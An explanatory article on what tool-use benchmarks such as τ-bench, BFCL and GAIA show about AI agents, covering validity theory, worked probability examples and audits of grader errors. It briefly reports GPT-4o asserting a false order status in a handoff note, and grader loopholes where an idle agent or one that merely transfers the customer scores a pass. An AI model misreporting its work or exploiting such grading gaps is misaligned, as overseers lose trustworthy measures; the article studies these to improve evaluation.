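# What success on one tool-use benchmark shows about an AI agent's general capability

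## What tool-use benchmarks test and what is concluded from them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by operating software. It might search a database, run code or change a booking, and it chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. A tool-use benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The result is usually the percentage of tasks the agent passed. People use that percentage to rank models, to choose one for a product, and to argue about how capable AI agents are in general. The last use requires the most assumptions, because a benchmark contains at most a few thousand tasks and general capability isn't limited to any fixed set.

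The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic based on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions fit the systems described below.

### One customer-service task from request to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) imitates the help desks of an online shop and an airline, and the paper prints several attempts by OpenAI's model GPT-4o in full. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent cannot see the database directly and works through 15 tools, small programs for jobs such as looking up an order or exchanging a delivered item. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of these programs, giving the function's name and a value for each argument.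 A program called the scaffold puts the shop's written policy and the tool descriptions into the model's prompt, runs the calls, returns the results and stops the attempt after 30 actions. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees.

In the first shop task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from one order. Rossi wants a full-size mechanical keyboard with clicky switches and coloured backlighting, but would accept one with no backlight. Rossi also wants a smart thermostat that works with Google Home.

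Rossi first gives the order number and mentions "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for an email address, Rossi gives a name and postcode instead, and the agent uses a tool to find the customer number from these. Rossi then describes the keyboard. The agent looks up the order, which lists five items, the credit card used and the status "delivered". It takes the keyboard's product number from that record and looks up the 20 versions on sale. The ideal one is out of stock. The agent offers two alternatives, Rossi chooses the unlit keyboard at $269.16 and confirms, and the agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. This changes the order's status to "exchange requested".

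That call caused the agent to fail the task, because the shop's policy allows only one exchange call per order and tells the agent to collect every item into a list first. When Rossi brings up the thermostat, the agent finds the right replacement, gets a confirmation and calls the exchange tool again. The tool returns an error because the first call changed the order's status from "delivered". The agent then passes the case to a human colleague and insists in a note that the status is "delivered".

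A grader is the rule, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeds. The τ-bench grader is a program that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the only end state that the script and the policy permit. For Rossi, that state has both items under exchange, but the actual database had only the keyboard. If the customer asked for information, the grader also searches the agent's messages for the required figures. Each check is worth 0 or 1 and the reward is their product, so an agent that gets one of two items right scores the same as an agent that does nothing. The grader checks nothing else about the conversation, so an agent could pass without ever asking the customer to confirm, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

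GPT-4o's average success rate was 61.2% on the 115 shop tasks and 35.2% on the 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also estimated the chance that it would solve the same task in eight out of eight independent attempts, which was under 25% for shop tasks. GPT-4o therefore solved many of the shop tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the design is still in use. *T1-Bench* (2026) also has a simulated customer, tools and policies, and it covers more service domains.

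### A function-calling item

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) call their benchmark the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. It contains many much shorter tasks. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, shows one in full. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants to know the probability of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one tool, which calculates binomial probabilities from three numbers. To pass, the model must request that tool with n = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.6, but it doesn't need to know the answer, which is about 0.13%.

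BFCL grades most single-turn items by comparing the model's call with a reference call. The grader parses the call into a function name and arguments (an abstract syntax tree), so differences in formatting do not matter and the function does not have to run. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of BFCL in which models make their calls by writing Python code. Each function in that version only returns the arguments it received, so a correct request for the weather in Ottawa returns those arguments and no weather data.

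BFCL has since expanded beyond such items. According to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's software page, the second version added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, the third added conversations of several turns, and the fourth added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn ones in the third version. The grader for the multi-turn cases compares the state of the system after each turn, which is closer to τ-bench's method. A BFCL score can therefore mean different things depending on which categories it includes. In 2025 Patil and colleagues found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but that memory and long-horizon reasoning were still open problems.

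### Which tasks have calls that depend on one another

The two tasks differ in length and, more importantly, in how their calls connect. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes a task *x* as a graph *G* = (*C*, *E*), where *C* is the set of calls the task needs and *E* is the set of dependencies between them. A pair (*c*₁, *c*₂) in *E* means that call *c*₂ uses the result of call *c*₁.

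The die question has one call and an empty *E*. The Rossi task, solved properly, has five calls: find the customer (*c*₁), fetch the order (*c*₂), look up keyboards (*c*₃), look up thermostats (*c*₄) and make the exchange (*c*₅). The order record supplies the product numbers for both look-ups, and the exchange needs item numbers from all three records, so *E* contains (*c*₂, *c*₃), (*c*₂, *c*₄), (*c*₂, *c*₅), (*c*₃, *c*₅) and (*c*₄, *c*₅). The graph omits two constraints. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, although no later call uses the customer number. The agent can also make the exchange only once, because the exchange alters the database.

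A task can require several calls that don't depend on each other. One BFCL item is a request for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift songs and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 songs, which takes two calls in either order. Popescu and colleagues found an empty *E* throughout the single-turn BFCL categories they used, and also in API-Bank, an older benchmark that mostly needs one call per task. NESTful, a set of 1,861 problems in mathematics and coding, emphasizes dependent calls. To average the multiples of 5 between 6 and 34, its reference solution computes 6 + 4 = 10 and 34 − 4 = 30, then adds these and halves the sum to get 20. The third call, the addition, needs the results of the first two. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies a similar idea to 191 long tasks, for which people mapped the evidence that an agent may need. Its scoring credits the calls that obtain this evidence and the preparatory calls that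 make them possible.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company to the shop and the airline in τ-bench. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer has 30 tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. The grader checks the final state, for instance whether the phone has service.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions with short factual answers that take some work to find. In one, the agent must identify an astronaut in a NASA photograph, find that astronaut's training group and work out which member spent the least time in space. GAIA does not prescribe any tools, and it marks a response correct if it matches the reference answer almost exactly.

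*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines eight environments: an operating system, a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, household chores in a text game, web shopping and web browsing. Its measures range from success rates to the share of a puzzle's plot that the agent uncovers.

| Benchmark | Calls or steps in a task | Do later steps need earlier results? | What the grader checks |
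|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | usually one call | no | the call |
| BFCL, single-turn | one call, or several separate ones | no | the call, against a reference |
| BFCL, multi-turn | several calls over a conversation | they can, through the stored state | system state after each turn |
| NESTful | several calls | typically | the calls and the computed answer |
| τ-bench | several calls and messages | often | final database and required information |
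| τ²-bench, telephone domain | several, shared with the customer | often | conditions on the final state |
| GAIA | from one step to many, with any tools | usually | a short answer |
| AgentBench | about 5 to 35 turns, by environment | usually | depends on the environment: for example task success, or progress in a game |

### The abilities that one task draws on

Passing the Rossi task would have required several component abilities at once. A component ability is a separable skill that a task may call for.

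- Reading the request: the first message speaks of exchanges in the plural, and the wish for a backlight comes with a fallback.
- Choosing a tool: the shop has different tools for returning a delivered item, exchanging it and modifying an order that has not yet shipped.
- Filling arguments: the exchange call takes an order number, a payment method and two lists of ten-digit item numbers in matching order.
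- Ordering steps: both product look-ups have to come before the exchange.
- Tracking state: after the first exchange the order no longer has the status that the agent read earlier.
- Obeying policy: the agent may exchange once, and only after the customer has agreed.
- Noticing errors: the failed second call was a clue to the agent's own mistake, and GPT-4o took it for a fault in the system.
- Declining when the task is impossible: the backlit keyboard was out of stock, and in the airline domain some customers ask to change basic economy flights, which the policy forbids.

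The die question tests little beyond reading the request and filling in the arguments. Other BFCL categories require choosing among two to four tools, or include requests that none of the tools can serve.

Researchers divide these skills in different ways. T-Eval, a benchmark that *TinyLLM* (2025) describes, separates instruction following, planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding and review. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, uses the record of an attempt to check the tools called, the arguments, the resulting state and the values in the final answer. Any such list is partly a matter of convenience, but all of them would reveal differences that a single pass rate does not show. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed GPT-4o attempts at shop tasks and attributed 55% to wrong arguments or wrong information, 25% to wrong decisions about the rules and 19% to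 requests that the agent only partly completed. Another agent could have the same pass rate but fail for these reasons in different proportions.

The telephone tasks separate skills more cleanly, because Barres and colleagues could vary one demand while keeping the problems the same. Agents' pass rates were about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled every tool themselves. Solving the technical problem and getting another person to carry out the solution are evidently different skills, at least for the models of 2025.

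### From a score to a claim

Suppose an agent passes 80% of τ-bench's shop tasks. People might conclude any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. The agent, in this scaffold, passes about 80% of these tasks.
2. It would do about as well on similar tasks, with new customers but the same shop, tools and policy.
3. It is good at using tools, including tools and settings that the benchmark does not contain.
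4. It has other component abilities, such as planning or recovering from mistakes, and would show them in other kinds of work.
5. It is generally capable.

The first claim describes results measured on the benchmark, and it is supported only if the grader is sound and there were enough repeated attempts. Every later claim also predicts results on tasks that nobody ran.

Writers often move from a weaker claim to a stronger one without saying so. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) introduces BFCL as the recognised standard for assessing "agentic behaviors" and then tests its models on two single-turn subsets. The results support the second claim, and perhaps part of the third, but the wording fits the fourth.

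The clearest example of the fifth claim comes from Mialon and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that a system able to solve GAIA "would arguably be a competent General AI" under a published scale of AI progress. Their reasons were that the questions are varied, that people find them easy (they got 92% right, against 15% for GPT-4 with plugins), and that an agent has little chance of guessing answers that take many steps to find. Agents have since improved greatly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions.

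But the GAIA paper also notes that an agent can answer most of the questions through different combinations of abilities, for example by remembering a fact or by looking it up, so a correct answer does not show which abilities produced it. The benchmark excludes tasks that require an agent to do more on a website than click, such as uploading a file or booking a meeting, so a perfect GAIA score would not show whether the agent could exchange Rossi's keyboard.

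A narrow test can also rank models in an order that hardly anyone would accept as a ranking of general capability. On the 309 BFCL items that Patel and colleagues used, with calls in the ordinary format, OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024 got 81.9% right and its GPT-5.6-Sol, from 2026, got 72.2%. If these scores measured general capability, they would imply that OpenAI's newer model was less capable than its older one. Patel and colleagues warn against relying on any single model's result.

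### Correlation, general factor and construct validity

Three terms from statistics and psychology are useful for judging the stronger claims.

Across the twelve models in the original τ-bench results, scores on shop tasks and airline tasks had a correlation of 0.72. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where a high score on one test always goes with a low score on the other, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where the scores rise together along an exact straight line. GPT-4o raises the correlation because it was above the twelve-model average on both kinds of task, by 28.9 points on shop tasks and 10.5 on airline tasks. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, was 14.6 points below average on shop tasks but 6.9 above it on airline tasks, which lowers the correlation. A model's shop score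 was thus a fair guide to its airline score, though a poor one for Mixtral. With only twelve models, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

When scores on many tests all correlate positively with one another, statisticians may find a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation. One number per model then predicts a good part of its standing on every test. The factor summarises the scores, and could result from one underlying ability or from several that developers happen to improve at the same time.

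Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. One kind of evidence is a high correlation with other tests. Another comes from removing something the ability should depend on and checking whether the score falls. Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench partly to measure how well agents follow rules. When they deleted the policy document from the prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where most of the rules are close to common sense. For GPT-4o, the airline score was therefore reasonable evidence of following written rules, while the retail score was weak evidence.

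## The steps of the argument from a score to an ability

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what a measure is, and the answer determines whether the experiment with the deleted policy is enough to call τ-bench's airline score a measure of rule-following. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three influential accounts and asks which one suits language models. The choice of account affects which experiments a researcher would run.

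### Three accounts of construct validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed their account of construct validity for traits such as anxiety, where no single observation establishes how much of the trait a person has. They define a construct as an attribute that a researcher postulates and expects test performance to reflect. A construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs with one another and with what people can observe.

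Their example is a test, X, that has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of how tense a student is and with how badly the student thinks under electric shock, and it does, at 0.45 and 0.55. If it measured ambition, it should correlate with social class and career aims, but it is hardly related to either. The results therefore support interpreting X as a measure of anxiety rather than ambition.

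For a tool-use score, this means writing down predictions before looking at the data. If τ-bench's shop score measures skill with tools, agents that score well should do well with unfamiliar tools, their scores should fall when someone removes the tool descriptions, and the scores shouldn't depend much on how many obscure facts a model remembers. Training gives another check. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish coaching that improves a pupil's intellectual work at school from coaching that improves only test-taking, and regard a test that responds to the second kind as a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A developer who trains a model on BFCL-style calls could check whether the model gets better at other tool tasks too.

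Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state validity as a degree. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition isn't creativity. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does need creativity, then, tentatively, at least 0.60² = 36% is relevant. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Squaring the correlation between τ-bench's shop and airline scores gives a rough figure of 52% shared variation, but doesn't show what the two sets of tasks share, which could be an ability or just a format.

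A failed prediction doesn't show which part of a network is wrong. If two tests of the same ability don't correlate, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory.

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, shifted the focus of validation from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. In their account, a researcher validates a claim or decision by spelling out the reasoning behind it and finding evidence for each assumption. In one of Messick's examples, a teacher reads a spelling test aloud. A low mark shows that the pupil failed to spell the words, but concluding that the pupil can't spell also requires ruling out deafness, inattention and lack of interest. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for educators, describes three of Kane's inferences and the evidence each one needs. Scoring goes from a performance to a mark, and the evidence includes how the examiners chose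 and trained their raters. Generalization goes from the mark to the whole domain of the test, so it matters how the examiners sampled the items. Extrapolation goes from the test to real life, and the evidence includes how authentic the test setting was.

A shop that wants to put an agent on its help desk because the agent passes 80% of τ-bench's shop tasks would have to show that the simulated customers behave like its own and that its policy is no harder to follow than the benchmark's. Because Messick counted the consequences of using a test as part of validity, the shop would also have to consider how much the agent's mistaken exchanges will cost. Freiesleben reports the objection that this makes validity so broad that nobody can say when a researcher has established it. Freiesleben's own complaint is that the account gives little help in defining the construct. For example, someone could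 argue carefully that an agent is good at planning without ever saying how planning differs from following instructions.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes mercury expand. The τ-bench policy experiment doesn't meet this standard because it changed the prompt, not the model. To meet it, a researcher would need to find whatever in the model tracks, for example, an order's status, weaken it, and show that the agent then fails the tasks that depend on it but still passes the others.

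Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet do this for language models. Researchers who study models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben thinks it would go too far to stop crediting models with abilities for this reason, as a defender of the causal account could propose, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do, whether or not the words name anything inside them.

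### The case for networks, and a test of it

Freiesleben concludes that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best available for research on language models. Borsboom and colleagues had objected that psychology can define few, if any, of its theoretical terms by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben answers that psychologists had to work with thin networks of relations because they can't easily put the same people through dozens of tests, whereas researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model.

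The procedure has four steps. Researchers first write down a network that specifies which narrow tasks make up the ability and which other abilities it should or shouldn't correlate with. They then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that its items are representative, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and that it predicts the outcome it stands in for. Next they combine the task scores into a weighted average, compute it for many models, and compare the correlations with the ones they predicted. Finally they resolve any mismatches by changing either the benchmarks or the network. In his worked example, reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities and places a general factor above them. Reasoning should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

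Freiesleben concedes that a theory of human minds may not fit language models, but would usually doubt the benchmarks first when the theory's predictions conflict with the data, because benchmark design is immature. This preference is risky because researchers who always blame the benchmark could keep using a human category long after it has stopped fitting the results.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models, with each benchmark labelled by the concept it is supposed to measure. Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed with each other no more than they agreed with a knowledge benchmark, though they should agree more if both measure reasoning. A single ability estimate per model also predicted the answers to reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two separate estimates did. The method can tell concepts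 apart when they differ enough, since it clearly distinguished refusing harmful requests from refusing harmless ones.

How a benchmark is scored also mattered. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a concept and whether they share a score format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. They left out tasks with more than one turn, so they didn't test agent benchmarks like τ-bench. They also didn't remove the effect of a general factor. Still, if two tool-use benchmarks both grade by comparing databases, some of their agreement may come from the shared grading method.

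### Four links between a pass and an ability

The three accounts define ability differently, but under all three, the argument from a pass rate to the claim that an agent has an ability can fail in much the same ways. This argument has four steps.

1. *The grader marked the attempts rightly.* This link breaks if a careful reader of the records would fail many of the passes, or pass many of the failures.
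2. *The agent passed by the intended route.* This breaks if agents still pass after someone removes what that route requires, or if the records show that the answer came from somewhere else, such as memory of a published test.
3. *The result holds for new tasks.* This breaks if the pass rate drops on new customers, tools or rules that are no harder than the old ones.
4. *The result extends to other abilities.* This breaks if agents with high tool-use scores do badly at planning, remembering or recovering from errors, or if scores on those abilities are unrelated to the tool-use score.

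Kane's scoring inference corresponds to the link about grading, and his generalization and extrapolation inferences cover much of the last two links. Whether the agent took the intended route needs separate attention because a total score doesn't show how the agent earned it. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take the test, and cited a Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Animal psychologists also use control conditions, since an animal may pass a test of causal understanding by using a simpler habit.

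A wrong grade undermines every inference drawn from it. A shortcut makes the score poor evidence of the ability, but the score may still predict results on new tasks quite well if the shortcut also works there.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build their framework in *Measurement to Meaning* around the wording of the claim. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which can't. They then ask whether the claim is about the thing measured and, if it isn't, whether the evidence supports the claim directly or only through an inference about some ability.

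τ-bench is one of their examples, because Anthropic has presented it as a test of "agentic tool use". The pass rate on the shop tasks is a criterion, and so is the share of a company's own exchange requests that the agent would handle. To get from one to the other, the company can check, across several agents, whether τ-bench scores predict success on a sample of its requests, and it needs no theory of tool use to do so. Skill with tools is a construct, and a claim about it needs much more.

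Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People have used a system's accuracy on GPQA to claim that it can answer such questions, that it can answer specialized scientific questions in general, and that it has general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond current human specialisms. The accuracy figure is the same for all three, but each claim needs more evidence than the one before. The framework uses five forms of validity, and the last column of the table below shows how they apply to τ-bench's shop tasks.

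| Form of validity | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover what the claim covers? | a comparison with the mix of requests that real shops receive |
| Criterion | Does the score predict an outcome people already trust? | agreement with agents' results on a real help desk |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the ability and little else? | strong correlations with other tool-use tests, weaker ones with unrelated tests |
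| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | similar pass rates with new tools, policies and customers |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | signs that developers who chase the score don't neglect other skills |

For claims about constructs, the framework draws on Cronbach and Meehl. Salaudeen and colleagues say that an explicit nomological network for AI is vital and that the field doesn't have one.

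### A hypothetical example: what one pass is worth

Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 300 have some ability, such as keeping track of how their own actions change a database. Before testing an agent, an observer should give it a 30% chance of having the ability. Agents with the ability pass a certain test 90% of the time, while those without it pass 60% because the test has a shortcut.

On average, 270 of the 300 agents with the ability pass, as do 420 of the 700 without it. Of the 690 agents that pass, 270 have the ability, so a pass raises the observer's belief that an agent has the ability from 30% to only about 39%.

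Now suppose the designers add a control that blocks the shortcut, and the pass rate among agents without the ability falls from 60% to 10%. Only 70 of those agents pass, so 270 of the 340 passes come from agents with the ability. A pass now raises the probability that an agent has the ability to about 79%, although agents with the ability score the same as before.

The quantity that changed is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a pass with the ability divided by the probability of a pass without it:

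posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

The prior odds are 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 without the control and 0.9/0.1 = 9 with it. A high pass rate determines only the numerator, so the denominator has to come from a control or from agents known to lack the ability.

Adding more tasks of the same kind may not help, because a shortcut that works on one task may well work on the next. If passes were independent, five of them without the control would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise belief to about 76%. In the extreme case, where any agent that passes one task passes all five, the other four passes add no evidence and belief stays at 39%.

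A failure on the uncontrolled test is more informative than a pass. Of the 310 agents that fail, only 30 have the ability, so a failure lowers the probability that an agent has it from 30% to about 10%.

### A hypothetical example: five abilities and one total

Suppose next that the grading is perfect and there are no shortcuts. Suppose also that every task needs five abilities: reading the request, choosing tools, filling in arguments, tracking state and recovering from errors. Each works or fails independently, and the agent passes a task only if all five work.

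An agent that is 95% reliable at each of the five abilities has a pass rate of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An agent that is perfect at four of them and 77% reliable at recovering from errors has about the same pass rate. Nobody could use the pass rate alone to distinguish the two agents or to identify the second agent's weak ability.

The difference would show up in other work, such as a long job that requires ten successful recoveries and little else. The evenly skilled agent would finish it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the agent with the weak spot about 7% of the time (0.77¹⁰). An agent whose weak spot was choosing tools instead would finish it every time. The same 77% score is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 7% to 100% on this job.

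Reading the failures would help tell the two agents apart, since one agent's failures would have five causes in similar proportions and the other's would all have the same cause. Real abilities aren't independent, though, and an agent that is good at recovering can make up for a poor choice of tools by trying again, which makes that weakness harder to see.

### How much evidence benchmark papers offer

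*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark builders give evidence of validity. The initial pool was 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, from 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They recorded how each paper defined what its benchmark measures, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

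Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that a benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, the first step in building a network of predictions. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of these papers a reader can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

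These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, most of which can be matched to a step in the argument. For grading, they say designers should check any automatic reading of answers and report sample sizes and uncertainty. For the route to an answer, designers should measure only the intended phenomenon, prepare for contamination (test items leaking into training data), and analyse errors to see whether models fail for the reasons the benchmark is about. For new tasks, they should sample items that represent the whole range and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that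 bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. Success on it wouldn't predict success with larger numbers. For claims about abilities, designers should define the phenomenon, test its parts separately and justify the benchmark as a measure of it. The reviewed papers treated 61.2% of their phenomena as composites, including the "agentic capabilities" of AgentBench.

Measuring only the intended phenomenon is awkward for tool use. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* points out that a model that is bad at writing JSON, a structured data format common in benchmarks, could look incapable of many other things. It suggests comparing the model's results with a baseline that tests only the formatting. But a tool call is itself structured data, so formatting can be part of the ability being tested. An agent that gets the formatting wrong should fail if the claim is that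 it can operate a shop's software, but the same failure is misleading if the claim is that it knows which tool to use.

The review applies its recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The benchmark's designers described its difficulty as a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions, probably because of contamination. The review concludes that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that people who use it to make claims about logical reasoning need to explain that inference more clearly.

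## Whether a recorded pass is a real success

Correct grading is the easiest of the four links to check, because a person can read the record of an attempt and decide whether the customer got what they asked for. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and found that every common kind of grader passes some failures and fails some successes, often enough to change which agent looks better.

### Three kinds of grader and how they fail

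Some graders compare the agent's call with a reference call, as BFCL does for single-turn items, so a wrong reference produces a wrong grade. Gurram audited the references in a benchmark of simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 360 of 945 tasks, the reference contradicted the request the agent saw. Often the program that generated the tasks had picked one value, such as a product number, for the request and another at random for the reference, so an agent that looked up the right product would fail. Average accuracy was 27.5% with the stored references and 46.8% with references derived from the requests.

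A correct reference can also be too narrow. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a test that requires four calls in a fixed order. An agent that skips an unnecessary look-up of the customer's profile would fail it, even if the agent makes the correct booking.

Comparing the final database with the expected one avoids this problem, but it works badly when the expected database matches the starting one. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-Bench task in which a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The database didn't change, and the grader recorded a pass.

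The audit also found the opposite error in a task where the customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and gave the correct total, $402 + $306 = $708. It failed because the grader searched its message for "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations. The audit mislabels this task as retail, although it is about flights.

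The third method is to ask another language model whether the attempt succeeded. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent was asked how long a route takes and answered "45 + 8 minutes". The correct answer was 63 minutes, but WebArena's grading, which relies partly on a model judge, accepted the agent's answer.

### An audit of four tool benchmarks

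Vaghasiya and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They ran one agent on each of four benchmarks, and three experts read the requests, calls, tool results, state changes and final responses. Their review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 tasks, or 18.5%. Two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, connect agents to large collections of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.

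| Benchmark | Grader | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | matches calls and system state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-Bench, retail | compares databases and checks messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

A benchmark's score can be off by less than its share of wrong verdicts, because wrong passes and wrong failures offset each other. On τ²-Bench, the grader wrongly failed eight attempts and wrongly passed three, so the pass rate was five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points, too low. The audit covered only one agent per benchmark, so it can't show whether the errors would favour some agents over others.

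A model judge can also reach a different verdict on the next run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 points, so two runs would typically differ by about six points. In LiveMCPBench's software, a model writes criteria from the task's text and then a model judges the attempt against them, so the criteria can change between runs. The agent also made new attempts each time, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the variation came from the agent and how much from the judge.

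The observed standard deviation was surprisingly large, at slightly above 4.7 points. It would be about 4.7 points if every task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, and smaller if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard. This suggests that few of the tasks passed or failed consistently.

The same team proposes a benchmark called Tool-Veritas. After each turn, a program checks the simulated environment for required changes, such as a new file or calendar event, and an attempt that misses one can't pass. A model judges only qualities such as whether the agent's confirmation to the user was adequate, never questions of fact. If a call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark counts these repairs separately from first-time successes.

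Experts agreed with 401 of Tool-Veritas's 420 verdicts (95.5%) on six models and 70 tasks. In the other 19 cases, Tool-Veritas marked an attempt as a failure when the experts would have passed it. The tasks and most of the models differ from those in the audit, so some of the improvement may come from easier cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none of these errors and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had six, so Claude led GPT-4o-mini by eight tasks according to Tool-Veritas but by two according to the experts.

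### The agent that did nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that only returned empty responses on the original τ-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged original.

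Several real agents have scored below the idle agent's 38%. On the 50 airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 20% for its o3, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 therefore failed at least four tasks that the idle agent passed, presumably because it changed bookings it should have left alone. Refusing a persistent customer takes skill, so not every agent's score includes 38 unearned percentage points. But the grader can't distinguish an agent that understood the policy and refused from one that never read the request.

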